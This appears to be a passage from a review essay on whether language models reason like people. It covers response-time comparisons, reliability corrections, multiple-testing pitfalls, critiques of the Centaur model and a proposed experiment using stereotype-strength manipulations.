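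Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the step from similar performance to similar mechanism the "ascription fallacy". Many different internal procedures can produce the same answers, so matching answers don't show that people and models use the same procedure. They also acknowledge that it is unreasonable to require a model to be a perfect copy. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked in 1945 that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A claim about a shared procedure therefore has to specify the level of detail. For example, De Neys's theory describes two answers with different strengths and a threshold for deliberating, and a model could share those features with people without having anything like neurons.

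A match can be useful even to researchers who don't think people and models share a procedure. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* uses models to estimate how much of people's behavior the statistics of text could explain. If a model trained only on text shows the same effect as people, the effect alone doesn't prove that people rely on anything beyond those statistics, such as physical experience. In several case studies, the same manipulation affected the models' probabilities and people's judgments, but it explained variation in the judgments that the probabilities didn't, so the paper concludes that text statistics weren't sufficient in those cases. It also considers the objection that this standard is too strict, because a model's probabilities also depend on word frequency, typical phrasing and how the text is split into tokens.

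### Layers and seconds

Layers differ from seconds in more than their units, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, make clear. They define reasoning as a search that moves through intermediate states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), ..., sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁), where k is the first step at which H(x, sₖ) = 1

Here x is the problem, each s is a state, each f is a step, and H is the test for whether the solver has finished. The choice of the next step and the number of steps both depend on what the solver has found so far. Someone who tries 10 cents, notices that the total is wrong and tries again takes more steps than someone who doesn't check, and so has a longer response time.

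A forward pass runs every layer for every item, so it has no stopping rule. The "time to decision" that Hu and colleagues measured is therefore a point that researchers pick out on a curve afterwards, not the moment when the model stops. The number of steps can vary only when the model produces a reasoning trace.

The argument about stopping applies mainly to searches that may need any number of steps. The bat-and-ball problem needs only a few, and a model might complete them all in a single pass.

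Human response times vary with the item, but only partly because of thinking. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* uses data from people who labeled 10,000 small images by clicking one of ten labels arranged around each image. Responses typically took between one and two seconds, and finding the label and moving the mouse plausibly accounted for about a second of that. If people recognize a car in 0.3 seconds and a deer in 0.6, the deer takes twice as long to recognize. But with another second for finding and clicking the label, the response times are 1.3 and 1.6 seconds, so the deer takes only 23 percent longer.

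The study's image network always runs five processing steps, so its "time" on an image is an approximation, based on how heavily its answer depends on the later steps. This measure correlated with human response time at 0.30, or 0.26 after the researchers controlled for how much people disagreed about the label. Among the 3,565 images that everyone labeled the same way, the correlation was still 0.21. Disagreement therefore doesn't fully explain the correlation, but the researchers caution that this doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

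### Averages that describe nobody

Most comparisons use the average response of many people, which may not resemble any one person's response. Suppose half of a group takes 2 seconds on item A and 10 seconds on item B, while the other half does the reverse. Both items average 6 seconds. A model that writes 300 tokens about each item matches these equal averages but doesn't resemble anyone in the group. This could easily happen with competitor items, since some people solve the bat-and-ball problem at once and others have to work it out.

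How closely a model matches people also depends partly on how many times researchers run it, as with Arthur's averaged trace lengths. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* had models rate words on various scales. A single rating from a model didn't match the human average, but the mean of ten ratings came close. The paper presents this as evidence that the models weren't just recalling published averages, because a model that recalled an average should give it every time.

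Comparing whole distributions avoids part of the problem. If people's answers fall into two groups, a model that resembles individual people should produce answers from both groups over many runs, not an answer halfway between them.

### Correcting for noisy data

Noise in the human data weakens a correlation, so a model that perfectly captured how hard each item is would still correlate with measured response times at less than 1. Psychologists describe the amount of noise through reliability, which is roughly the correlation they would get if they repeated the measurement with a similar group of people. The usual correction is:

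corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(human reliability × model reliability)

De Varda and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.57 within tasks. Suppose the response times have a reliability of 0.75 and the trace lengths have a reliability of 1, meaning they contain no noise. The corrected correlation is then 0.57 / √0.75, or about 0.66, and the share of variation that trace length accounts for rises from 32 to 43 percent.

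Researchers can also use reliability to work out the highest correlation a model could reach. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* scored statements by how much people treat them as common sense. The researchers repeatedly split their 2,046 participants into random halves, and the two halves' scores correlated at only 0.60 on average. The best models, which included the older Falcon-180B, correlated with people at 0.41 to 0.43.

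The maximum correlation a model could reach is higher than 0.60, because that figure compares two half-sized groups whose scores are both noisy. A standard formula gives a reliability of 2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75 for the full group. A model that knew the true scores would then correlate with the full group's scores at √0.75, or about 0.87. The best models therefore reached about half of the possible correlation, whereas dividing by 0.60 would give 70 percent.

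The correction can mislead if the estimate of reliability is poor. With a reliability of 0.3, the observed 0.57 would become 1.04, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction also accounts only for random noise. Longer problems slow nearly everyone down, so the influence of problem length is reliable, and the correction magnifies it along with the rest of the correlation.

### Choosing among many measures

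Chance can also make a match look stronger than it is. A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Hu and colleagues' study of layers involved thousands of combinations, far more than 20. Such tests are rarely independent, since neighboring layers give similar readings, so the chance of any false positive is usually lower than the formula gives. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests is a simple remedy. With 20 independent tests at the 0.25 percent level, the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5 percent.

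Another check is to test the layer on held-out items, like the texts that Hayakawa and Saggion set aside, because a layer that scored best by luck has no special advantage on them. Researchers can also preregister a study by publishing their hypothesis, measures and planned analysis before they collect the data. Readers can then tell whether the reported test was the one planned or the best of many.

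Neither method removes a confound that is present in every set of items. Vankov and colleagues give the example of Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates how closely image networks resemble the brain's mechanisms for recognizing objects. When other researchers manipulated the images, they found that the networks' predictions depended largely on the backgrounds, not the objects. New photographs with the same kinds of background would not have exposed the problem. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, 2026) likewise warn that weak methods and overlooked confounds can create a false match between language models and brains.

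### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Centaur performs well on held-out data from a wide range of experiments, but that hasn't settled whether it works like a person. Binz, Akata and colleagues made the model by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They trained it only to predict what people chose.

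The researchers held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the choices those people made. Centaur's average surprisal was 0.44 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64 percent for the actual choice. The average was 0.58 nats (about 56 percent) for the original Llama and 0.56 nats (about 57 percent) for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when the researchers changed an experiment's story, for example from spaceships to magic carpets.

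Centaur also predicted response times, although its training data contained only choices. People tend to take longer when several responses are about equally likely, so Binz and colleagues used the spread of each model's probabilities to predict nearly four million response times. The regression using Centaur's probabilities explained 87 percent of the variation, compared with 75 percent for Llama and 77 percent for the specialized models. These percentages include variation explained by the regression's adjustments for differences between groups of data, such as slower and faster participants, so Centaur's probabilities alone explain less than 87 percent.

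*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times in a row may well press it again, whatever the task.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested how much Centaur relies on the task itself by altering the prompts for the four tasks on which it matched people best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer "J", or removed everything except the record of earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the earlier choices. But it did significantly better with the original prompts, so it does use some of the information that was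 removed.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions. The misleading instruction to always choose J is a somewhat unfair test of this, because the rest of the prompt shows a person who clearly doesn't always choose J. A system trained to predict that person's choices is right to rely on the earlier choices instead of the instruction. But the result shows that Centaur can fit people's choices without correct information about what they were asked to do, so the fit is poor evidence that it performs the task the way they do.

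Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. If someone picks the left button 55 times and then, after the rewards change, the right button 45 times, a rule that always repeats the person's last choice predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But when the rule plays on its own, it keeps repeating its first choice and never switches, even after the rewards change.

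Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game of this kind, in which one option pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds reverse after 50 rounds. In some runs Centaur never switched. The original Llama predicted choices less well but switched more convincingly. A standard learning model, rather than people, generated the choices to be predicted, so the game tests Centaur's flexibility more than its resemblance to humans.

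Their other tasks used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about as many points as people on the same task (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, and a model can match people's scores without exploring more in longer games as people do. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people and predicted their choices less well than a specialized model did.

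Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. Vankov and colleagues cite an experiment in which it perfectly repeated 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple manipulations, and that even accurate predictions would not explain behavior. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, because it offers no mechanism.

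Da Pelo and colleagues stress that Centaur was trained to agree with human responses, so its good fit is unsurprising. A match that appears without such training needs more explanation. De Varda and colleagues' correlation is more interesting because nobody trained R1 to take longer where people do. Llama's results are informative for the same reason, since it predicted people's choices almost as well as the specialized models without any training on Psych-101. Even Llama isn't independent of people, though, because it was trained on text that people wrote.

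The strongest case for Centaur is its usefulness as a research tool. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more trustworthy than others. One explanation, generated by DeepSeek-R1, was that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule didn't. In these cases, people had followed a better expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A revised rule that blends the two strategies fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and is simple enough to test as an account of how people decide. Centaur's predictions led to this hypothesis about people, although Centaur itself may work quite differently.

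### Whether the objections prove too much

Some skeptics deny that language models have any cognition to compare with ours, citing the models' training, mechanism or strange mistakes. Similar arguments would often count against human cognition too.

Grzankowski and colleagues dispute the argument from mistakes, which says that a model with an ability would succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so a model that fails at one of these tasks probably lacks the ability. They reply that people also fail in predictable ways. After studying a list with words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many people confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it, but nobody concludes from this that they have no memory.

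A failure can also have causes other than a lack of the ability being tested. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but they may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. The error may therefore come from how they receive the word rather than from an inability to count.

A model trained only to predict text may still be able to reason or hold beliefs, because the origin of an ability doesn't determine whether it exists. Evolution selected people only for survival and reproduction, and they can reason. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that arguments from a model's training can weaken the case that it has a mind but don't refute it, and that these arguments tend to assume what they are meant to prove.

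Rathkopf and Millière's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* calls it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a model's strategy just because it differs from the human one. A different strategy can still perform the same task, as when someone adds numbers by picturing an abacus.

These replies answer a blanket dismissal of model cognition, but they don't support the claim that models think the way people do. Grzankowski and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming this. They accept attributing beliefs and desires to models in some cases, but urge more caution about consciousness. A model could reason by a procedure of its own, and then both Dujmović and the defenders of model cognition would be right. For example, Centaur's perfect recall of 256 digits is a strong reason to doubt that its memory works like ours, but no reason to deny that it can store information.

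### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Anna's and Ben's results looked alike until they got a pile of cards already in order. A good test of models needs a similar condition, where different procedures should give different results. For competitor items, researchers could vary how tempting the wrong answer is.

A new set of base-rate problems could keep the numbers the same and vary the description of the person from slightly to extremely typical of a boxer. Suppose the numbers give the correct answer a strength of 0.6, and three descriptions give the tempting answer strengths of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. De Neys's formula gives uncertainties of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.7, so people should deliberate most over the middle description. If effort instead grows with temptation, it should be greatest for the last description. A model that has learned to write a standard amount about problems of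 this form should write traces of about the same length for all three.

People and models would have to be tested under conditions as similar as possible, with the same wording and answer options. People would answer under a deadline and a memory load and then without either, while the same model would answer each item many times, both with and without a reasoning trace. A separate group of people would rate how typical the descriptions are, so that the researchers could preregister where they expect the peak. The descriptions would need to be equally long, and each answer word should be correct in half of the items so that a preference for one word isn't mistaken for a temptation. New items would limit contamination, and a held-out set would keep the researchers from picking a layer that fit only by chance.

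Even if people took longest, and the model wrote its longest trace, on the same description, the model might have written more for some reason other than the stereotype's pull. To test this, the researchers would need to change that pull inside the model. Bertolazzi and colleagues found directions in a model's layers that push its judgments toward "valid" or "true". With a similar direction for the stereotype, researchers could weaken its pull without changing the problem's wording.

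On the most tempting item, reducing the stereotype's pull from 0.9 to 0.6 would make the two answers equally strong. If competition between the answers drives the model's reasoning, this reduction should lengthen the trace, which few other explanations would predict. An equally large change in a random direction should not lengthen it. If reducing the stereotype's pull also left the trace unchanged, competition would probably not be what makes the model write more, no matter how closely its token counts followed people's response times.
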